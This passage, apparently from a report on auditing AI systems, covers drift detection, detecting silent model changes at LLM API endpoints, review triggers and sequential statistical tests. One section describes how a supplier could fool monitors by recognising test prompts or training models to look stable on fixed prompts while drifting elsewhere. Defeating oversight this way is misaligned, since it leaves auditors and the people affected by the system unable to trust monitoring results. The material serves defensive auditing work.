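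Base-rate drift falls in between, and an example shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose 5% of a lender's borrowers default. Among those who default, 60% have an earlier missed payment on file, compared with 20% of those who repay, so 22% of all borrowers have one. The next month this share rises to 24%. If the base rate has moved and the 60% and 20% figures still hold, the default rate must have doubled to 10%. But if the lender is just attracting more people with a missed payment on file, and borrowers with and without one default as often as before, the default rate has risen only to 5.2%. The new files are consistent with both explanations.

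Researchers have built many methods for estimating base rates from cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) compared several under simulated concept drift, and all became less accurate as the drift grew.

### Solozobov's fraud experiment

Solozobov studied the problem using 590,540 real online card payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days of data, and the rest was split into five monitoring windows. In each window, three monitors tracked the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features, without data on which payments were fraudulent.

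Solozobov then injected drift into the data. The input drift test added growing amounts of random noise to three features. The concept drift test left the features unchanged and relabeled more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate in the last window was 0.2%. A mixed case combined noise with changed labels. The monitors counted as detecting drift if their combined reading differed enough from the reading on unaltered data.

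A separate simulation covered blind periods of 30 to 180 days in which no new outcomes arrived. It tracked Solozobov's own 0-to-1 score of how far a firm could still rely on its evidence. The score combines how complete, recent, reliable and representative the evidence is, and anything below 0.5 counts as insufficient.

| Injected drift | Windows in which monitors detected it | Evidence score at day 60 |
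|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.418 |
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 | 0.346 |
| Inputs and labels | 5 of 5 | 0.290 |
| Labels only, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.242 |

The monitors were certain to miss the relabeled fraud because they had access only to inputs and scores. Neither had changed, so the readings matched those for the unaltered data. The monitors did catch every case of input drift, but the noise was large enough to push one monitor 13 times past the end of its scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about small or gradual input drift. Relabeling fraud as legitimate also lowers the base rate of fraud, so the undetected case was not pure concept drift.

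The evidence scores depend heavily on Solozobov's choices. The weights are a matter of judgment, and the formula discounts evidence as it ages. Even without drift, the score drops below 0.5 after about 32 days, partly because the fraud model was deliberately weak to begin with. The 32-day figure is therefore not a general limit on how long evidence lasts.

In the last window, the relabeling lowered the score calculated from the actual labels from 0.167 to 0.008, but the score that Solozobov estimated from the monitors was 0.294 with or without it. A firm watching only the monitors would not have seen the drop.

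How much this matters depends on how often the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that monitors that watch only inputs rely on the inputs and this relationship often changing together. When both changed in Solozobov's mixed case, the monitors detected it. But fraudsters have reason to keep their payments looking ordinary, and a rise in interest rates could make a lender's existing kind of applicant riskier before it changes who applies. Some form of concept drift, a change in this relationship, seems to be common. Kivimäki and colleagues looked for real tabular datasets with input drift alone and found that every dataset in a recent benchmark also had concept drift.

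### Proxy indicators and when they mislead

A proxy indicator is an immediately available signal that stands in for an outcome nobody knows yet. In the earlier example, a proxy that revealed the fault after one day instead of 90 would reduce the number of bad decisions under monthly reviews from 21,000 to about 3,200.

Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a distribution has moved. The lender sorts applicants into bands, usually by credit score. For each band, it calculates (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*), where *q* is the new share of applicants and *p* is the old share. The PSI is the sum over all the bands. By a widely used rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023)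 traces this rule to Lewis.

Suppose the riskiest of three bands grows from 20% of applicants to 30%, the safest shrinks from 30% to 20%, and the middle one stays at 50%. The PSI is 0.08, which doesn't count as a substantial change under the rule of thumb, even though the lender now has 50% more applicants in the riskiest band.

The thresholds also don't change with sample size. With ten bands and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 for 100 new applicants, but only about 0.0009 for 10,000. A fixed threshold therefore gives a small lender too many false alarms and is too high to catch some real shifts at a large one. Samples near a threshold can fall on either side of it. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated credit applicants after a shift designed to have a PSI of about 0.25,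 and the index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated datasets.

A single band can cause a false alarm. The PSI has no upper limit, and a band that grows from one applicant in 10,000 to 5% of applicants adds 0.31 by itself. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns about this, correctly in principle, but uses a poor example. In it, an income bracket's share of good borrowers falls from 10% to 8% while its share of bad borrowers rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the standard formula gives less than 0.01 for either group. A more basic problem is that lenders can't tell from a high PSI whether the change is harmful, or rule out concept drift when the PSI is low.

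Confidence-based estimates are meant to measure performance directly. Many models attach a probability, or confidence, to each prediction. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and the same match holds at every other level. Its average confidence over a batch of decisions therefore estimates the share that are correct. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that, for a calibrated model, this estimate is right on average and gets closer to the truth as the batch grows.

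They then tested several such methods on batches of 500 simulated cases with increasing input drift. In the easier of two settings, the accuracy of most models fell by about three percentage points under the strongest drift, and the calibrated average-confidence estimate was typically off by one or two points. That is accurate enough to detect a lasting decline, but not always a single bad batch. In the harder setting, two of the simpler models were only about 52% accurate under the strongest drift, little better than chance. For one of them, a logistic regression, the estimate was nearly 80%, about 27 points too high.

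Newer methods correct for input drift. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and it beat the alternatives across more than 900 combinations of datasets and models built from US census data. But it may fail under concept drift or when new cases fall outside the range of the old ones, according to Kivimäki's slides on the work, *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025). Concept drift is a particular problem for any confidence-based method, because a model can stay just as confident after its predictions have stopped being right.

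All these methods also need a clear standard of right and wrong, which a default prediction has. For a chatbot's explanation of a loan, the firm has to write one, such as requiring the answer to mention the early-repayment charge.

A firm can also run a second model on the same cases and watch for disagreement. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to detect harmful shifts while ignoring harmless ones, with statistical guarantees that hold under certain assumptions. But comparing models won't reveal a flaw they share. A second model from another supplier would probably not have exposed the preference for elite founders, which Facchini found in all five suppliers' models.

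Early outcomes are sometimes a better guide. If a third of a lender's eventual defaulters have usually missed a payment within three months, the lender can estimate total defaults by counting the early missed payments and multiplying by three. Unlike the input monitors, this method uses real outcomes, so it can detect concept drift. The estimate becomes unreliable when the timing of missed payments changes. For example, if a new payment holiday lets borrowers skip their first three months of payments, there will be almost no early missed payments, although borrowers will still default later.

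Complaints can also reveal concept drift, because they come from people who have experienced the result. Solozobov expects them to lag the underlying change by days to weeks, which is much faster than waiting for defaults. But complaints rise and fall with staffing, seasons and policy changes, and a firm that makes its complaints form harder to find will receive fewer. Customers also have to notice the harm before they complain. Someone who has just received a loan they can't afford is likely to be pleased, and may not complain until they struggle with the payments, at about the time the lender's own records begin to show the problem.

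## Detecting a model change and reviewing when it happens

A lender that can't wait for defaults or complaints can test the model directly by sending it the same short prompt every hour. If the pattern of replies shifts, something in the system has changed, and the lender can detect this within a day or two. The lender won't yet know whether borrowers are worse off, but its last review may no longer describe the system it is using.

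### Labels from the supplier

Reading a label would be an easier way to detect a model change than running a test. APIs commonly return a model name with each reply, and OpenAI has also supplied a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration that produced the reply. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analyzed 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. None of the names, including those of pinned versions, kept a configuration stable enough to tie a safety finding to.

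A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders jumped within five weeks, although every reply in both runs carried the same model name. Some researchers therefore look for signs of change in the replies themselves.

### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some suppliers return the most likely tokens with the logarithms of their probabilities, called log probabilities. These log probabilities provide far more information than the chosen token alone, since a "Yes" looks the same whether its probability was 60% or 95%.

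Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for a reply of one token.
2. Record the log probabilities of the candidates, of which suppliers return between five and 20.
3. Repeat the request. The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because suppliers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines.
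4. Average each token's log probability over an earlier window and a later one. Take the size of the gap between the two averages, then average the gaps over all tokens. The result is the test statistic, *S*.
5. Pool the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate *S* each time. If the real *S* is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

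Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first window and −0.9, −0.8 and −3.1 in the second. The gaps are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so *S* is 0.3. The shuffling shows whether that is large compared with the endpoint's normal fluctuation.

The letter "x" has nothing to do with loans or insurance claims, but retraining usually changes all of a model's weights, so it also shifts the odds of unrelated replies. Longer prompts barely helped. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only a single step of extra training. They then scored how well each method distinguished altered models from originals, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer written answers scored 0.670. The difference between the first two is within the experiment's uncertainty,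 but at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

The researchers then followed 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one company, every hour for more than four months. They could not check which alarms were real, so they set a strict rule. Each hour they compared two neighboring windows of 24 replies and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Even so, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over 42.8 endpoint-years of tracking, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

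No company confirmed a change. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Anyone can download the weights of all but three of the 37 affected models. The company hosting such a model chooses the software, hardware and numerical precision, so the model can behave differently from one host to another, even though a customer might expect it to behave the same everywhere.

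### Border Input tracking

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. For the rest, they developed Border Input tracking, which needs only the text of the reply (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

It relies on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may pick either, and a slight change to the model can give one a clearly higher score.

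With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)), where *g* is its lead in score and *T* is the temperature. Suppose *T* is 0.01 and an update raises the first token's score by 0.05. If the tokens were tied, the first token's probability jumps from 50% to 99.3%. If the first token led by one point, its probability stays at practically 100%, so the update is undetectable. At a temperature of 1, the same update would raise the tied token's probability only from 50% to about 51%. The researchers proved more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit on tied prompts and vanishes on all others.

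Rounding and server fluctuations make exact ties common enough to find by trial, though in theory they should be almost impossible. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one reply. The tester then sends each of these border inputs 50 times to record the normal mix of replies. For each later check, the tester sends five border inputs three times each.

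Using five prompts makes a false alarm much less likely than using one. When a prompt's two possible replies are still tied, three samples will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt would often falsely suggest that the tie had broken. All five prompts would do so together only about once in a thousand checks.

On a similar set of altered models, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that reads only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change as lasting if the replies stayed near their old mix for at least four days and then away from it for at least four. Together AI's changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice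 the size. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. This figure is rough because the period was short, and the two studies followed different endpoints under different rules. The four-day requirement also excludes brief faults.

In a wider search, the researchers found at least one border input on only 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they looked. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. A bank that uses a reasoning model might therefore need another test.

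### Why OpenAI showed no changes

Log-probability tracking flagged no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate, about six changes would be expected, and if endpoints change independently, the probability of seeing none is about 1 in 400. So OpenAI looks steadier than most. But Facchini found that a dated OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, had a different pattern of bias in September 2026 than a year earlier.

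The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The tracking took place in 2025, so it can have covered only the first few months of Facchini's year. Finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, which would give any one model about a 35% chance of changing within a year. The strict alarm rule also misses small changes, and OpenAI's fingerprints are unstable, which suggests that the company often adjusts how it serves a model without changing the probabilities much.

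A buyer can't assume that OpenAI's record applies to other sellers. The researchers flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, which also serves OpenAI models.

### How long an audit stays valid

These rates let us estimate how long an audit stays valid. If changes arrive at random at a constant rate of *λ* per year, the probability that none has arrived after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). With *λ* at 0.86, the probability that an audit still describes the current system falls to one half after a little under ten months, and to e^(−0.86), or about 42%, after a year.

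| Company serving the model | Changes per endpoint-year | Same system after 3 months | Same system after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 58% | 11% |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 63% | 15% |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 81% | 43% |
| xAI | 0.4 | 91% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 0 (at most 0.43) | At least 90% | At least 65% |
| All ten companies | 0.86 | 81% | 42% |

If a hiring tool's underlying model changed at the average rate, a yearly bias audit under New York's hiring law would describe the model in use for only about eight of the twelve months.

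The 42% figure assumes that every endpoint changes at the average rate. If each company's measured rate is used instead, the average chance of finding the same system after a year rises to about 51%, because some companies change their systems less often. Missed changes make the true chance lower. For example, a content filter outside the model could start blocking answers about debt without affecting the reply to "x".

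A detected change may not matter to anyone. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares samples of short replies every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers. One of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking was probably also cosmetic, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. An audit's findings therefore probably have a better than 42% chance of still holding after a year, but none of the three monitoring studies measured how often a detected change affected a real decision.

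### Suppliers can get in the way

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, this would raise the cost of hourly tracking from $0.14 to a still trivial $1.70 or so a year. The method would suffer more if a supplier stopped returning log probabilities. Contracts could also hinder it, because many suppliers' terms restrict benchmarking.

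A supplier could also cheat by recognizing the letter "x" as a test and returning stored probabilities from the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught would hurt the supplier's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a supplier could deceive testers more thoroughly by tuning a new configuration to match the old one on the tests it expects, so that even unlimited queries don't expose the change. Border inputs are harder to anticipate because the tester finds them by trial and they differ between models, but a supplier could still learn them by watching which prompts are sent repeatedly.

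Ristea and Mavroudis propose pairing outside tests with cryptographic attestation, in which the supplier's infrastructure proves what it is running. This would give stronger evidence than a label, but it needs the supplier's cooperation, and some forms are too slow for everyday use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes to prove that one answer came from a particular mid-sized model.

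### Reviews that start when the model changes

A change trigger is a rule that starts a new review when the system changes. If a system changes 0.86 times a year, a firm that reviewed it after every change would do slightly fewer reviews than on a yearly schedule. If each review took two weeks, the firm would rely on an out-of-date review for under two weeks a year, compared with about four months on the yearly schedule.

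This arithmetic holds only if the firm detects every change and changes are rare enough to review one by one. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged nearly every sample of a model hosted by DeepInfra, but detected no changes in the same model when its creator, Moonshot, served it. A firm using DeepInfra would have been starting a new review every few hours, so firms need a rule for which changes require a review.

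Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty for the supplier:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Replies to a large set of fixed prompts move past a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

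The proposal has the advantage of covering parts of the system outside the model's weights, so a new safety filter would trigger disclosure even if nobody had yet noticed a difference. Outsiders can measure drift themselves, but they depend on the supplier to report a new system prompt. Suppliers could also train their models to behave consistently on the fixed prompts while drifting elsewhere, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving some to testers in secret. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations.

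These triggers were designed around suppliers' duties under the EU's AI Act, and a lender needs some of its own. A model that stops mentioning early-repayment charges may still score just as well on a general benchmark. To catch the change, the lender would have to include requests for loan summaries in its fixed prompts and decide how many omissions should trigger a review.

Facchini puts more of the work on the firm that uses the model. The firm should treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as grounds for a new audit, rather than leave it to the IT department, as many would. Retirement notices are especially useful because they come before the change. Mistral's three months' notice, for example, would have given a firm time to audit the successor before customers dealt with it. Changed fingerprints are less useful on their own because OpenAI's fingerprints change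 so often. A sensible order would be to run a quick behavioral test when the fingerprint changes, check a sample of real cases if the test finds a difference, and repeat the full audit only if the cases look worse.

### Version records

None of this works unless the firm can identify afterwards which system made a decision. Facchini recommends recording, with every reply, the model requested, the model the supplier reports using and any fingerprint. The firm should also keep the exact wording of its test prompts and its scoring rules, so that it can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

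Facchini's own study lacked such records, so Facchini had to compare token counts with old bills to confirm which models had answered in September 2025. They matched within a few percent for three of the four models. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far, so only the saved program code shows which model the study had requested. The software had, however, saved every prompt to a file. A lender investigating a year-old complaint about a refused loan could easily be unable to confirm which model it had used.

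A version record is only as reliable as the supplier's label. If auditors store a sample of the model's replies on the day of the audit, later testers can compare new replies with them even after the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

Auditing standards have been slow to address this dependence on suppliers. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and showed them to 128 practitioners. The practitioners strongly supported nearly all of them, but their comments led the researchers to add one they had not found in the literature, on components that outside suppliers control.

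### Combining dates and triggers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. To keep assessments current, auditors would check things more often the faster they change. They would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the API's behavior continuously with automated tools.

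Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would be downgraded automatically if one of them changed materially. Aviation has a similar rule, which requires an organization to seek an amendment to its approval when changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI models change more often than most certified products, and automatic downgrading can't work without agreement on how large a change should require a new certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no such agreement exists.

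Lawmakers have mostly let companies decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares laws on the most capable models as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, and to review their safety frameworks every year. Both laws also require disclosure when a developer has modified a model enough, but each developer sets that threshold and must describe how it decides that a model has met it.

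The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models relies more on events to trigger reviews. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must update its report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained access to more tools. The developer must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has materially undermined its earlier safety case. Here too, the developer judges whether a change meets these conditions.

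All these rules target severe risks from a few developers, so they would not require a supplier to tell a bank about a change in its loan summaries. A supervisor could still use them as models for a rule that does. The main weakness of such rules is that the company with the most to lose from a new review decides whether one is due.

### Many small changes

Kwon and Casper raise a harder problem. A developer might assess a model in January and adjust it daily through February. By March the model may behave very differently, but if the developer judged each adjustment immaterial, none of them will have triggered a disclosure.

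Suppose a lender starts a review whenever an update lowers the share of loan summaries that mention early-repayment charges by at least five percentage points. If the share starts at 98% and six updates each lower it by two points, it falls to 86% without triggering a review. The objection therefore holds for any rule that compares each version with the one before. If the lender instead compares each version with the last one it reviewed, the third update triggers a review, because the share has fallen six points to 92%.

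The choice of reference matters in the same way for automatic detection. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues compared neighboring windows, so they could have missed a slow drift. The monitor from Leshin and colleagues compares every new sample with a fixed baseline and adds up the evidence over time. In a trial, it detected a new model or a switch to lower numerical precision at the next hourly sample. It needed 18 samples to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

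That monitor adopts a new baseline after each change it flags, which suits an engineer who wants to know about the latest change. But if the lender decides that a flagged change is too small to review, the next comparison starts from the changed model and leaves out the earlier drift. To decide when to review, the lender needs a second baseline that stays fixed until the next full review.

Even a fixed baseline covers only what the test prompts measure. If they test only loan summaries, for example, small changes in how the model treats bereaved customers could add up undetected. A deadline for the next review, even if nothing has triggered one, limits how long such drift can go unexamined. A rule that combined the baseline and the deadline would start a review at the first material difference from the last reviewed version or at the end of a fixed period, whichever came first.

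## Sampling-based audits

Whether a review is scheduled or prompted by a model change, it covers far more decisions than anyone can read. A large lender's system may make millions of decisions a year, and a trained person might need ten minutes to judge one. Firms and supervisors therefore examine a sample. Its size depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how small a change they need to detect.

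### What a sample can prove

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen decisions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, the limit is about 1%, and with none in 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

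The total number of decisions hardly affects this limit, as long as the sample is a small fraction of them. An auditor who checks 3,000 files and finds no bad loans can claim the same 0.1% limit for a lender with 100,000 loans as for one with ten million. But 0.1% means up to 100 bad loans at the first lender and up to 10,000 at the second.

Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 3,000 will contain no failures about three times in four, and an auditor needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Small groups cause a similar problem. If 2% of a lender's customers are bereaved, a sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Even if all 60 cases are free of errors, the auditor can only conclude with 95% confidence that the group's error rate is below about 5%. The auditor can sample the group separately, for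 example by taking 1,000 bereaved customers, and then give each group its true weight when calculating the overall rate. This requires records that show who is bereaved, and auditors can't do it for a group that nobody has thought of.

Most real samples contain some failures. If 20 of 1,000 cases fail, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The auditor would have to quadruple the sample to halve that margin.

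### Why repeated checks mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the auditor uses it once. An auditor who repeats the test as cases accumulate, and raises the alarm at the first significant result, gives chance several opportunities. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which draws on work by the statistician Stuart Pocock, shows how the risk grows:

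| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If each of the five looks used only new cases, the risk would be 23%. It is lower here because each look reuses the earlier cases, so the results tend to agree. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* points out that a false alarm is inevitable with unlimited looks. Statisticians can fix the number of looks in a clinical trial in advance and set a stricter threshold for each, but a supervisor watching a lending system has no planned end and needs a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking.

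### The cumulative-sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. The auditor chooses a normal rate of bad outcomes, *p*₀, and a higher rate worth catching, *p*₁. The chart starts at zero, and the auditor updates it after every case:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ)

For a bad outcome, *s*ₜ is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀). For a good outcome, it is ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is slightly negative. The auditor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen threshold. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long run of good outcomes doesn't delay the alarm if outcomes later get worse.

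Suppose bad outcomes rise from 1% to 2% of cases. Each bad outcome adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the chart and each good one subtracts 0.0102, so about 68 good cases cancel one bad one. The chart tends to drift back to zero at the normal rate, but at the new rate it rises by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039, per case. A threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees at most one false alarm per 10,000 cases on average. With that threshold, detecting the rise takes about 9.21/0.0039, or 2,400, cases.

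| Rise in bad outcomes | False alarms tolerated | Cases needed | At 100 cases a day | At 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | One per 10,000 cases | 2,400 | 24 days | 2.4 days |
| 1% to 2% | One per 100,000 cases | 2,900 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 1% to 1.2% | One per 10,000 cases | 48,500 | 485 days | 49 days |

At 1,000 cases a day, one false alarm per 10,000 cases could mean one every ten days. An auditor who wants no more than one every 100 days has to use the second row, but this stricter standard adds only half a day to detection. Detecting a rise one-fifth as large takes about twenty times as many cases.

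An auditor who grades 100 cases a day does the same work over a year as one who grades 36,500 at the end of it, but could detect the rise within a month. A case can't be graded until somebody can tell whether it turned out badly, so any delay in learning outcomes adds to the detection time.

The 2,400 figure is conservative. An auditor who used simulation to tune the chart to exactly one false alarm per 10,000 cases could detect the rise in about 700 cases, by a standard approximation. Either way, the auditor must know the normal rate well. If the true rate is 1.5% and the auditor has assumed 1%, the chart will slowly climb to an alarm even though nothing has changed. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 graded cases.

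### Tests by betting

Tests by betting offer another way to check evidence continuously. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets, before seeing each case, that bad outcomes are more common than they should be. The auditor's wealth *W* changes with each case:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *p*₀))

Here *x*ₜ is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, and *λ*ₜ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is *p*₀, the bet is fair, and no strategy makes money on average. The probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*, by Ville's inequality. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore check the wealth after each case and stop as soon as the £1 becomes £20.

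If the normal rate of bad outcomes is 1% and the auditor's bet is about 1.01, each bad outcome doubles the auditor's money and each good one reduces it by about 1%. An auditor who starts with £1 has 73p after 100 cases if one outcome is bad, £1.48 if two are, and £2.99 if three are.

The logarithm of this wealth moves by the same steps as the CUSUM in the last example, but the CUSUM restarts at zero, while a single bet keeps losing money as long as the system behaves well. After 10,000 cases at the normal rate, it would typically take another 8,000 cases at the 2% rate just to get back to £1. A single bet therefore suits an audit that starts with a suspicion, but long-term monitoring needs a restart.

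In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) start a new £1 bet at every case and add up the wealth from all the bets. If the auditor raises the alarm when the total reaches 1/*α*, at least 1/*α* cases will pass on average before a false alarm. The CUSUM has the same guarantee but follows the most successful bet instead of the sum, so its threshold of ln 10,000 means that at least 10,000 cases will pass on average before a false alarm.

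Betting tests are mainly of interest for text and images, where nobody knows in advance what to count. An auditor who tracks one feature of a chatbot's answers will miss changes in the others, but tracking everything at once makes any change slower to detect. A betting test lets the auditor change what to look for during the audit, as long as each bet comes before the case it concerns. In one version, a language model reads the recent cases and proposes yes-or-no questions that might separate them from the earlier ones. The auditor rarely knows exactly what was normal before the change, so the method estimates it from a set of earlier cases. The proof that this controls false alarms applies to large sets, but 30 cases were enough in the experiments.

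The researchers tested this on a real update to an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from the 60 days before and after the update, along with the doctors' edits. The adaptive monitors all detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The learned questions showed that doctors now made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary text. Many rheumatologists also said the update had improved the notes, so the alarm had correctly detected a change that was an improvement.

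### Many firms at once

In an earlier example, fifty insurers shared a claims model, and an update raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 2.4% at each insurer. If each chart is allowed one false alarm in ten months, an insurer that checks all its 2,000 monthly claims would need about 26,000 claims to detect the rise, which takes thirteen months. A supervisor who pooled the claims from all fifty insurers would need about 36,000, which arrive in eleven days. But pooling works this well only because the rate rose at every insurer. If it had risen at just one, the pooled rate would have gone from 2% to 2.008%, and the supervisor would have missed the change.

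Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, looked for a test that works in both situations. Each stream of data, such as one insurer's claims, has its own bet, and the auditor combines the wealth from all *k* streams by one of four rules:

| Rule | When the auditor raises the alarm | When it is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | One stream's wealth reaches *k*/*α* | Few streams have changed |
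| Average | The average wealth reaches 1/*α* | Few streams have changed |
| Product | All the wealth multiplied together reaches 1/*α* | Most streams have changed |
| Balanced | Half the average plus half the product reaches 1/*α* | Either |

Suppose the auditor accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm, so the threshold is £100. If each of fifty insurers' bets has grown to £1.10, no single insurer looks suspicious and the average is only £1.10, but the product is £117, which triggers an alarm. If instead one insurer's bet has reached £5,000 and the other 49 have each fallen to 90p, the average is about £101, which triggers an alarm, but the product is only £29.

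The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with 250 streams. When only a few percent of the streams had gone wrong, the largest and average rules were fastest, and the product rule raised no alarm within 1,000 steps. When 30% had gone wrong, all four rules took similar times, roughly 140 to 200 steps. At 75%, the product and balanced rules were faster than the other two, taking about 50 steps or fewer.

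They also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten groups of images, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. Its predictions were noticeably biased in eight groups, and the product and balanced rules were fastest. When the researchers corrected the bias everywhere except in colon endoscopy images, the largest and average rules were fastest, and the balanced rule nearly matched them.

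A supervisor usually doesn't know how many firms a change has affected, so the balanced rule is the sensible default. However, its multiplication step treats the streams as independent evidence. If a storm makes claims harder to assess at all fifty insurers in the same week, the product can rise sharply even though no insurer's model has changed. The average stays valid when streams are related.

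### Audits that search for weak spots

Most cases in a random sample come from areas where the system works well. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose each case based on earlier results. The auditor tests the claim that every group above a minimum size (5% of cases in their experiments) meets a target accuracy. After each case, the auditor multiplies the evidence against that claim by the probability of the result under the suspected accuracy, divided by its probability under the target.

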